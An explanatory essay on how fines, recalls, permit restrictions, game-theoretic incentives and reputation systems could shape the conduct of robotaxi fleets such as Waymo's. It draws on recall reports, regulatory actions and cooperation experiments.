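# Using rewards, punishments and reputation systems to shape the behaviour of autonomous vehicles and other AI agents

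## What can a reward or a punishment act on when software drives the car?

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers grade such systems from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 3, a human drives or must stand ready to take over (Dong, van Arem and Farah, *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, 2025). A Level 4 car never requires anyone to take the wheel, but it works only under set conditions, such as inside one mapped part of a city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service of Level 4 taxis ("robotaxis") in the United States. It covers 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and the company claims more than half a million trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*,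 2026). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller services.

Self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and one another, and one party's gain is often another's delay or danger. Societies rely on incentives to influence how people drive. An incentive is a consequence, such as a fine, a toll, an insurance discount or an angry horn, that makes a choice more or less attractive to whoever makes it. The question here is whether incentives, especially reputation systems, can also make self-driving cars considerate. A reputation system records conduct, turns the record into a score or label, and lets others act on the result.

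A speeding fine deters a human driver because the human minds losing the money. A driving program owns no money and responds only to what its builders made it weigh, so a ticket alone would not change how the car drives. The legal paper *Liability for Robots* starts from the premise that robots are insensitive to threats of liability. An ordinary owner can do little in the robot's place, because although a driver can react to a blown tyre, a car buyer has few ways to prevent harm from defective code.

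Lemley and Casey (2019) argue in *Remedies for Robots* that the aims courts pursue after a wrong, such as compensation, punishment and deterrence, all run into trouble when the wrongdoer is a robot. They expect even an order to stop doing something to be difficult, because somebody has to translate it into software first, and they expect an order to take a positive action to be harder.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that punishment could act on a robot that had something like guilt. It treats human guilt as at least partly a mechanism for correcting errors: criticism from others leads people to revise how they see the situations in which they chose wrongly. Future robots would need a machine version of this to be useful in society, it argues. That may be right, but a robot would respond to blame only because a designer had built it to, so the designer's own motives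 matter too. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, starts with those motives, focusing on the legal incentives of profit-maximizing firms. Even if a car cannot, a company can act like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares nothing for ethical rules and considers only what the law will do to him.

### Where an incentive can enter

An incentive only works where something can respond to it. A self-driving car service has four such places: the software's training, its planning on the road, the company's profit and licence, and the customer's choice of car.

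Developers often let driving software learn part of its behaviour. A training program runs the software through recorded or simulated traffic, scores what it does, and adjusts the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is called the reward, and a penalty during training is a deduction from it. This works whether or not the software feels anything. Training makes the penalised manoeuvre rarer in the next version, but cars already on the road do not change their behaviour until they are updated.

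Planning happens while the car is moving. In a common design, the software generates several possible paths many times a second, such as braking, holding the lane or edging left. It scores each path by adding up numbers for factors like collision risk, lost time and harsh braking, then picks the path with the lowest total. A penalty here is a larger number in that sum. Engineers can change the number without retraining anything, but a larger number has no effect if the car doesn't recognise the situation it applies to.

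A penalty can also act on the operator, the company that runs a fleet (all the cars under its control, which normally share the same driving software), much as it would on any business. The registered owner pays a parking ticket whoever parked the car, so parking fines reached robotaxi companies early. Waymo received 589 tickets and $65,065 in fines in San Francisco in 2024, or less than $180 a day, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*. Moving violations were harder to penalise because a California citation had to name a licensed person. Since July 2026, the state's police can instead issue a notice to the manufacturer, which is the party able to correct the behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. If the manufacturer fails to correct it, the state's Department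 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend its permit.

Finally, the customer is the passenger who chooses between ride apps or the buyer who chooses between brands of car. Customer choice is probably the weakest way to encourage considerate driving, since the person choosing often gains from pushiness. A passenger late for a flight may well prefer a car that never lets other drivers merge. Customers do react to price and travel time, however, and restrictions on an operator's licence can change both. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* noted that the order could change routes, the length of rides and the cost of a Waymo compared with an Uber or a Lyft.

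### One penalty, followed through

A 2025 Waymo recall shows how these places connect. Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars began to stop and then drive on. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo had built its software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of its way.

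So the cars broke the law out of a misplaced courtesy. What did the penalties for it act on?

The penalties fell on the operator, Waymo. The company knows of 12 police citations caused by the fault that made its cars pass school buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It is hard to tell how much the citations contributed to the correction, because Waymo's own monitoring had already detected a first case, on September 22, that had not been ticketed. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and by November 17 all 3,067 affected cars had it.

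By then the penalty had changed the software, which no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. The change reached the last car 18 days after the decision and eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo did not disclose whether engineers had set that ranking by hand or the software had learned it. If it was learned, engineers would have to retrain that component before they could test a new version.

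Customers played almost no part. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school (Education Week, 2026). Waymo refused the Austin request, saying it believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In one of the later Austin cases, the car had no passenger who could have been displeased.

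That case also shows that a fast change can miss. The violations went on after the update, the Austin district told Education Week. On January 12, 2026, as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a human who advises the cars from a distance: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Raising the planner's cost for passing a school bus would not have helped, given that the car had just received the answer that there was no such bus. The thing to correct was the work of the company's staff, which an incentive can reach only through the operator. (Five other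 vehicles passed the same bus, so the law was not doing wonders with ordinary traffic either.)

Operators can move faster than this when they restrict where the cars go rather than change how they drive. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and carried on into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep all 3,791 cars away from such roads. The final repair was still in development when the company filed the report in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, one day after a cluster of incidents in freeway construction zones, and installed new software on the cars between June 16 and June 29. In November, the DMV found that Waymo's cars were again driving into active construction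 zones despite those corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An operator can bar its cars from a road within hours and send out new priorities within weeks, but the new priorities may not cure the fault.

### How a fleet differs from a million drivers

Unlike a penalty that changes shared driving software, a fine on a human motorist improves, at best, that one motorist's driving. Templeton (2020), in *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code*, notes that the world has a billion drivers, each a separate party, but that any one area will have only a handful of driving systems, and the whole world perhaps a hundred. Representatives of every system in a city could meet with the regulator in one room, agree on what considerate driving means, and be held to that agreement afterwards.

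Shared software makes this possible because one update corrects every car, but it also means that a bad update gives every car the same fault. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they don't all start making the same new one in the same month. A routine software release introduced the school-bus fault. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco.

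An operator can also use what one car encounters to change every car in its fleet. By May 2026 Waymo was drawing on 170 million miles without a driver, which would take a person driving 15,000 miles a year more than 11,000 years to cover. The cars also keep logs. A human who cuts somebody off has usually forgotten it soon afterwards, but an operator can review a recording weeks later and work out what the car did, as Waymo did with the event of September 22. However, the operator holds those logs and has an interest in how they are interpreted. In Austin, the evidence against Waymo came from cameras on the school buses.

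### Three seconds against twelve

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A car comes down a ramp to join a busy road, and a car already on the road can slow down to open a gap. Yielding delays the car on the road by 3 seconds and saves the merging car 12, so traffic as a whole gains 9 seconds.

The driver on the main road loses 3 seconds by yielding and gets nothing in return. The 12 seconds gained by the driver on the ramp are an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser does not count. A self-interested driver who will never meet the other again has no reason to yield. If everyone is on the ramp as often as on the main road and always yields, each driver saves 9 seconds over one turn in each position, compared with nobody yielding. Yet in every encounter, the driver on the main road saves 3 seconds by refusing. This is a social dilemma,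 a situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Dong and colleagues find such dilemmas at merges, roundabouts, junctions without signals and left turns across oncoming traffic. These dilemmas do not all have the same structure, so game theorists draw up separate payoff tables for them.

Engineers could influence the choice, for example, by having the planner count the other driver's time. If each second of that driver's time gets more than a quarter of the weight of the passenger's, the 12 seconds the driver saves outweigh the 3 the passenger loses, and the car yields.

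Or the two could meet again. In a repeated game, the same parties play over and over, so today's conduct can affect tomorrow's treatment. This allows direct reciprocity, in which I treat you according to how you treated me. If yielding now can bring a 12-second favour later that refusing would forfeit, yielding is worthwhile once the chance of getting that favour exceeds one in four. Between two human strangers in a large city, the chance is close to zero. In indirect reciprocity, I treat you according to how you treated others. I can only do that if I know how you treated them, and what I know or believe about your past conduct is your reputation.

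When two large operators serve the same city, their cars will meet every day, even though two particular robotaxis may never meet twice. Templeton's proposal relies on these repeated encounters between fleets. If a car of one brand cuts off a car of another, the victim's operator shares the record, and every cooperating fleet stops making room for the offending brand until it reforms. He thought a company would be crazy to invite such treatment for one brief win, at least while its own cars were not the majority on the road.

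A large operator can also gain from yielding when no one reciprocates. Suppose an operator values the time of all its cars equally and its cars make up a share *s* of traffic. Yielding to any car on the ramp delays its own car by 3 seconds and saves its other cars 12*s* seconds on average, so the operator gains once *s* exceeds one quarter. But because the operator knows where its cars are, it gains more by yielding only to them, which leaves every other car on the ramp waiting the full 12 seconds. Templeton saw a similar danger in his own scheme and wanted regulators to stop groups of cars from ganging up on the rest.

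## Where do road users gain by not cooperating?

Road users need an incentive to cooperate only when one of them would gain by refusing, and in most encounters nobody would. For example, a driver who will reach a junction five seconds after another car loses nothing by letting it go first. Game theorists look for the exceptions with a payoff table, which lists what each party gets for every combination of choices.

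*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Two cars approach from opposite ends. If both slow down, they can pass each other. If only one slows down, the other pushes through at speed. If neither slows down, both have to stop and lose more time than if both had slowed down. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows what you would earn in this game and two similar ones, chicken and the Stag Hunt, using the points from the experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). To "defect" is to refuse to cooperate.

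| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Both defect | 30 | 0 | 50 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a driver gains 30 points by pushing on, whatever the other driver does. Pushing on earns 100 rather than 70 if the other slows down, and 30 rather than 0 if the other pushes on too. A penalty of more than 30 points would therefore make slowing down the better choice in both cases. In chicken, each driver wants the other to give way, and both lose most if neither does, so the best choice is the opposite of the other driver's. A rule about who goes first, such as a stop sign, largely settles who gives way. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Drivers defect only because they fear that the other will, so a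 believable signal that they will cooperate may help more than a fine.

The merge that costs one driver 3 seconds and saves the other 12 fits none of these columns, because only the driver on the main road has a choice to make. It becomes a dilemma only over many merges. (Drivers can also gain at the expense of people they never meet, by adding to the queue on a popular route, where a price is the usual remedy.)

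### Taking the crash out of chicken

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied what happens in a game of chicken when a safety system prevents the crash. Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Suppose that reaching the far end without leaving the road is worth 10, swerving reduces this by 3, and a crash leaves both drivers with 0. The pair do best by taking turns to go straight, which gives each driver an average of 8.5, compared with 7 if both always swerve.

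Now give both cars automatic steering, which swerves at the last moment if the driver has not, at a cost of 2. These are your payoffs:

| Your choice | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual steering | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 8 | 10 |
| Swerve | 7 | 7 |

With automatic steering, a driver who goes straight gets a payoff of 8 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if the other swerves. Swerving gets 7 in either case, so going straight is now always the best choice.

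This new game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Shirado and colleagues call it one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Here, drivers get 8 each if both go straight and 7 each if both swerve, so mutual defection is better for both. The same holds for any numbers as long as the automatic swerve takes off fewer points than the manual one. The drivers have, however, lost the habit of taking turns, which gave them 8.5 each on average, so they are half a point worse off per encounter. If the automatic swerve took off less than 1.5 points, half of what a manual one takes off, they would score more by leaving everything to the machines than by taking turns.

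The team tested this with 150 pairs of people recruited online. Each participant drove a robot car about 6.5 centimetres long over the internet, watching through its camera, while their partner's car came the other way down the same road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played 10 rounds. In each round, the bonus started at $1.50 and fell with time, and a player who crashed or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing.

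The main experiment used 120 of the pairs, 15 in each of eight conditions. The cars had manual control only, automatic braking, automatic steering, or both systems. Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". Automatic braking stopped the car once, at a set distance from an obstacle, and left the rest to the driver. In the cars with both systems, an automatic swerve gave a lower payoff than a manual one, so the game was still chicken, but without the head-on crash.

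With manual control and no messages, exactly one player gave way in 34.6% of rounds and the cars crashed in 10.7%. In the remaining 55% or so, both swerved. Players seldom took turns across rounds unless they could send messages, and with automatic steering they never did:

| Share of rounds in which players were taking turns | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 5.3% | 24.7% |
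| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking increased how often one player gave way to the other, to 48.6% of rounds, probably because the stop gave people time to work out who should go. It did not measurably reduce crashes. Automatic steering did, but with it one player gave way in only 4.7% of rounds. People drove faster, hardly used the messages and mostly left the swerving to the machine.

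The payoffs explain most of this, but not why pairs with both systems took turns no more often when they could send messages, even though taking turns would have earned them the most. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who can't crash head-on stop seeing the other driver as someone who shares their problem. The researchers also scored each player's driving by how much it benefited the player and the partner. The share that was purely self-interested rose from 13.6% with manual control to 79.3% with automatic steering, but these figures overstate the change because the scoring gave players no credit when the machine swerved for them.

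The players with automatic steering also earned more money than anyone else. Among pairs who could send messages, they made $0.654 a round, against $0.558 with manual control, and they earned more than the pairs who managed to take turns. On the paper's model, that means the automatic swerve cost less than half as much as a manual one, in which case nobody lost money by going straight. People may have lost some satisfaction, which is harder to price, since players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, however much they had earned. Players with manual control earned 14.7% less, which the paper calls a surcharge they paid for the chance to reciprocate, but they did not choose to pay it, because the experimenters had assigned players to cars at random.

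For the last 30 pairs, the team switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. Players who gained it almost immediately stopped giving way. When players lost it, the team found no significant rise in giving way and no change in speed or messaging. This could mean that a norm of reciprocity takes longer to build than to destroy. But only 15 pairs lost automatic steering, and they had just five rounds, or at most two and a half minutes of driving, to change their behaviour.

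These were people driving with assistance, but the change in payoffs carries over to self-driving cars. A system that reliably prevents the crash also removes one of the reasons for giving way early.

### How many real lane changes are dilemmas?

The experimenters built the road so that the robot cars met head-on in every round, but encounters in ordinary traffic are easier. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) looks for dilemmas in 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of 20-second recordings that Waymo's cars made of themselves and the vehicles around them in several American cities. A human driver moved in front of another human driver in 5,397 of the lane changes, a human moved in front of a Waymo car in 1,706, and a Waymo car moved in front of a human in 533.

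The researchers first used a clustering program to sort the vehicles that changed lanes into two groups, based on ten measurements such as how long the manoeuvre took and how sharply the vehicle crossed the line, and labelled the gentler group cooperative. They did the same for the vehicles just behind the gap, and labelled the group that slowed down cooperative. By these labels, Waymo's cars were cooperative somewhat more often than human drivers. When changing lanes, 69.0% of Waymo's cars were cooperative, against 57.9% of human drivers, and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them, the shares were 33.1% and 26.1%.

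Next, the researchers fitted a model that inferred the payoffs from drivers' choices. In the model, each driver looks at the speeds and gaps just before the lane change and picks the more rewarding behaviour, with some random error. The researchers used it to produce a payoff table for every lane change. A lane change was a dilemma for a driver who would do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but who still had a reason to defect. That reason was either greed (the driver does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating too) or fear (the driver does worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too).

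About 4% of the events were dilemmas for the vehicle changing lanes and about 11% for the vehicle behind. Nearly all of these dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts, and very few were games of Chicken. Only 33 events, fewer than one in 200, were dilemmas for both vehicles, and all were between human drivers.

If those figures are right, incentives would make little difference in most lane changes. But the figures may well be too low, because the data contain only lane changes that succeeded. They omit drivers who signalled, found that nobody would open a gap and gave up, which are the cases in which refusing worked. The test also requires the benefit of cooperating to come from the same encounter, so it would leave out the merge example, where the driver on the main road gets nothing back.

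The payoffs also involve a good deal of guesswork. When the model predicted a particular combination of choices, it was right only about half the time. Chung and colleagues present the work as a method rather than as conclusions about traffic, because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

They also simulated what might happen over time. They put 400 vehicles on a grid, each either always cooperating or always defecting. The starting shares of cooperators and defectors came from the recordings. At each step the program picked one of the recorded lane changes at random, and every vehicle played it with its neighbours, once as the vehicle changing lanes and once as the vehicle behind. Each vehicle could then copy the strategy of a neighbour of its own kind, human or automated, and was more likely to do so if that neighbour had earned more.

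Cooperation rose over time in the traffic as a whole, whether automated cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of it. When vehicles interacted with neighbours up to three cells away, all 20 runs ended with every vehicle cooperating. However, when automated cars made up only 20% of traffic, their own level of cooperation barely changed unless the program occasionally shuffled the grid.

The simulation does not establish that real traffic will become polite by itself. Every simulated vehicle took both roles equally often and could see how well its neighbours were doing, whereas real drivers see little of how others benefit from courtesy. The recordings also contained no lane changes between two automated cars, so the researchers had to assume that a Waymo car would treat another Waymo car exactly as it treats a human driver.

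### The car that always gives way

In the earlier chicken game, the benefit is 10 and swerving reduces it by 3. If you know that the oncoming car will always swerve, you get 10 by going straight and 7 by swerving, so going straight gains you 3 with no risk of a crash. People around a cautious self-driving car are in this position. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a pedestrian who knows the car will be neither drunk nor distracted can cross safely, provided that it has room to brake. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the Freezing Robot Problem, people learn that they can always step out in front of the machine, and it yields to one after another and gets nowhere.

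Other people's conscience gives human drivers some protection against being exploited, but it may not protect machines. *Algorithm exploitation*, by Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which people played a game once, for money, with either an anonymous person or an AI program. In the game of chicken, 69% cooperated with a person and 56% with the program. Yet 70% expected the program to cooperate, about the same as the 67% who expected a person to.

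The gap was widest in a game where participants already knew that their partner had cooperated, with 75% returning the favour to a person and only 34% to the program. In a Stag Hunt, where taking advantage of a cooperator doesn't pay, the difference was too small to be significant, which suggests that people wanted the gain and were not simply hostile to machines. In another game, people who took advantage of a kind partner reported much less guilt when the partner was a program.

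How widely this effect applies is uncertain. The chicken result, the closest to driving, was weaker when the team repeated the experiment with a different description of the program. The effect may also depend on the country. When Karpus and colleagues later gave the same instructions to 600 people in Japan, 56% returned the program's favour and 66% returned a person's, a difference that could easily be chance. The programs in these games also had no passengers to delay, whereas a robotaxi often carries one.

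The lane-change recordings from real roads offer a rough check, and they do not show people bullying Waymo's cars. By Chung and colleagues' counts, human drivers who moved in front of a Waymo car did so gently 61% of the time, compared with 57% when they moved in front of another human. When a Waymo car changed lanes, 32% of the human drivers behind it slowed down, compared with 25% when a human changed lanes. This doesn't prove courtesy, since Waymo's cars might, for instance, leave longer gaps, so that nobody has to force a way in. But it does suggest that how people treat a program in a one-off game for a dollar or two may not predict how they drive near a robotaxi.

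In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where he works, Karpus asks whether a polite car should become more aggressive to be useful if exploitation does become common.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) presents a model called Sequential Chicken, which covers two cars meeting at a junction without signs, or a car and a pedestrian where there is no marked crossing. Both move along a row of squares towards the point where their paths meet, and on each turn they choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. Working backwards from the last square gives each side's best strategy, in which the chance of slowing down starts low and rises towards one half as the two get closer. Once one side slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first. Neither side is ever certain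 to yield, so the other always has some reason to.

The one-shot chicken game shows how large this threat has to be. If a crash leaves you with 0, you have a reason to swerve only if the other car is more than 30% likely to hold its course, because going straight then earns you less on average than the 7 you get by swerving. Real crashes are far worse. If a crash leaves you with minus 2,990, a chance of one in 1,000 is enough. Since a smaller threat is enough when the crash is worse, supporters of the approach can fairly say that a car would hardly ever need to carry out the threat.

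Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, gave a real vehicle this strategy. They asked 27 people to walk across its path 20 times each. The participants read on a printed sheet that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to place a foot on every tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. An experimenter rode on board, holding a switch that would cut the power if released.

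Pedestrians went first in 57% of the moments of real conflict and the vehicle in 43%. This split is weak evidence about the strategy, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point to help whoever had just lost. The pattern of yielding is more informative. People became more likely to slow down as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But the model fit best when it assumed that they valued avoiding a "crash" at only 3 seconds of their time, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The pedestrians may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or they may have trusted the person with the switch.

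Soni and Fox did not compare their vehicle with one that always yields, so their results can't show that the threat prevented exploitation. The best evidence on that point came from three unplanned emergency stops by the experimenter. Each time, the pedestrian admitted to having tested the operator on purpose and said they would not have been so aggressive without the safety switch, which made them sure that the vehicle would stop.

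The objection is that somebody eventually gets hit, because a threat is credible only if the car sometimes carries it out. If each side holds its course in one encounter in 1,000, they collide once in a million encounters. If each of the half a million trips a week that Waymo claims included two such encounters, the policy would cause about one collision a week. Some of the people hit would not have known they were in a contest, such as small children or pedestrians who could not see the car. An operator would also have to write the risk into its software in advance, which a court would probably judge more harshly than a human driver's lapse. Soni and Fox could not take the risk even in a laboratory, because the law forbade their vehicle from ever hitting a participant.

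They suggest that a larger chance of a much milder penalty, such as the car coming uncomfortably close, could replace the small chance of a collision. That would be less dangerous, though a car that deliberately comes close has less room if its brakes or sensors fail. A penalty could also come later and involve no danger, for instance if fleets kept records of discourteous drivers and stopped making room for them.

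## Do fines, recalls and permit restrictions change how robotaxi fleets drive?

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated breaking a rule as a choice with a price. In the simplest version of his model, a penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. A $100 fine that catches one offender in ten deters anyone who would gain less than $10. The condition assumes that offenders can do this sum and that they are able to comply. A robotaxi company can do the sum better than most motorists, but it can't always make its cars comply.

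### What parking tickets cost a fleet

Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 up to mid-July, according to city transport data reported in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines totalled $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

Nobody knows what share of illegal stops leads to a ticket. If it were one in 50, the expected fine would be about $2.30 per illegal stop. A robotaxi that takes in $30 an hour (also an assumption) earns that in a little under five minutes. Stopping illegally would therefore cost more than driving one minute to a legal space, but less than spending ten minutes finding one.

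The one-in-50 figure may be too high. A little over a quarter of Waymo's cars are in the Bay Area. If they make a proportional share of the half a million weekly trips the company claims, they stop about 260,000 times a week to pick up or drop off passengers. In 2026 they received about 145 tickets a week, or roughly one for every 1,800 stops. At that rate, one illegal stop in 50 would draw a ticket only if one stop in 36 were illegal. If Waymo's cars stop illegally more often than that, the expected fine per illegal stop is below $2.30. This estimate is rough because many of the stops are outside San Francisco.

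Little evidence suggests that the fines have reduced illegal stopping. Tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026, while the Bay Area fleet grew from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200. The number of tickets seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the fleet, or slightly faster. At the 2026 rate, the tickets cost Waymo about $2 a day for each Bay Area car.

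The tickets are also concentrated in a few places. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, lists 577 at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, about seven a week, and 369 at another address two blocks away. In Austin, 64 of the 83 parking citations that Waymo's cars received were for stopping in tow-away zones, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. An operator could probably prevent many of these by moving a few pick-up points on its map. Perhaps Waymo decided to pay the tickets rather than inconvenience its passengers.

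Herger explains illegal stops more charitably, saying that a car often has no legal place to stop near its passenger because private cars fill the kerb. He would rather the city gave more of that space to shared vehicles. Waymo similarly told The Washington Times (2025) that most of its violations happen after drop-offs, and that a car typically uses a restricted zone when the alternative is a busy road or a spot far from the rider's destination. In both accounts, stopping illegally benefits the passenger but leaves other people worse off. San Francisco's transit agency attributed more than two hours of lost service in 2024 to Waymo cars that had parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles.

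The city could raise the fine, *F*. With a fleet, it could also raise the probability of a ticket, *p*, because the cars record where they stop. If Waymo had to report every illegal stop, a $2.30 fine would deter as much as a $115 fine does when one illegal stop in 50 leads to a ticket. But the company would then have a reason to design stops that are technically legal and still block the bus.

### California's notice of noncompliance

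Unlike parking fines, the notices that California police can now issue for moving violations carry no financial penalty. The motoring site Wheelfront points out that they are neither tickets nor fines.

Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged violation can leave a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the driving could have injured someone and marked it for priority review. A company that misses the deadline risks its permit.

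The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company has to correct. It can restrict or suspend the permit if the company repeats violations or fails to correct them, a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. It can also revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a phrase the rules do not define, according to lawyers at Covington writing on Inside Global Tech (2026).

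So a notice deters a company only as much as the company fears what the DMV may do next. If one notice in 1,000 led to a restriction that cost the company $20 million, each notice would carry an expected penalty of $20,000, far more than any traffic ticket. If the DMV never acted on notices, the company would face little more than paperwork.

The DMV has seldom acted against manufacturers. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly counted only two actions since the state first allowed self-driving cars. The rules adopted in April 2026 may change this, because they let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A regulator is more likely to impose a penalty that fits the fault than to shut down a whole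 service, and companies have more reason to fear a penalty it is likely to use.

It is too early to test this on the notices themselves. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* lists them among the data that companies must report, but no count seems to be public yet. The count will also depend on where the police are, because an officer has to observe the violation. A car that cuts someone off on an otherwise empty street at 3 a.m. will probably not get a notice.

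### The closed freeway lanes

The best-documented permit restriction began in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, one Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, a safety committee at the company restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. The committee restricted freeway driving again after seven incursions around San Francisco on May 18.

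Waymo identified two possible causes. The software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or did not recognise the construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that it sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance.

In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them the right priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car had the new software, though Engadget dates the return to July. In September it added freeway rides in Austin.

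Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a company filing that reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 6, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened these conditions again on November 10 and 11.

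On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a fourth that had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

Potter dates these two incidents to November 5 and 6, but KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), published on November 17, places both in the previous week, which fits the filing better. If KQED is right, both happened after Waymo had tried to contain the problem.

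Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state. On November 19 it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars, but at the end of the month it still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane fault. The California order will stay in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo reported 13 incursions in the spring and 11 in the autumn, after the June correction. The correction may still have had an effect, since the fleet and its freeway network grew in between and the rate per mile may have fallen. Nobody outside the company can tell without the number of freeway miles in each period.

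### When the cars can't comply

Waymo gained nothing by sending cars into closed lanes, so the gain *g* in Becker's condition is zero or less, and a $1 fine should have been enough to deter it. Its cars still entered closed lanes 24 times, because a penalty can't correct software that fails to recognise a row of cones.

A penalty can, however, affect how much people at the company decide to spend on detecting closures, how much evidence they collect before returning to freeways, and how quickly they expand. The company gains from cutting corners on these decisions because freeway rides are faster and attract customers.

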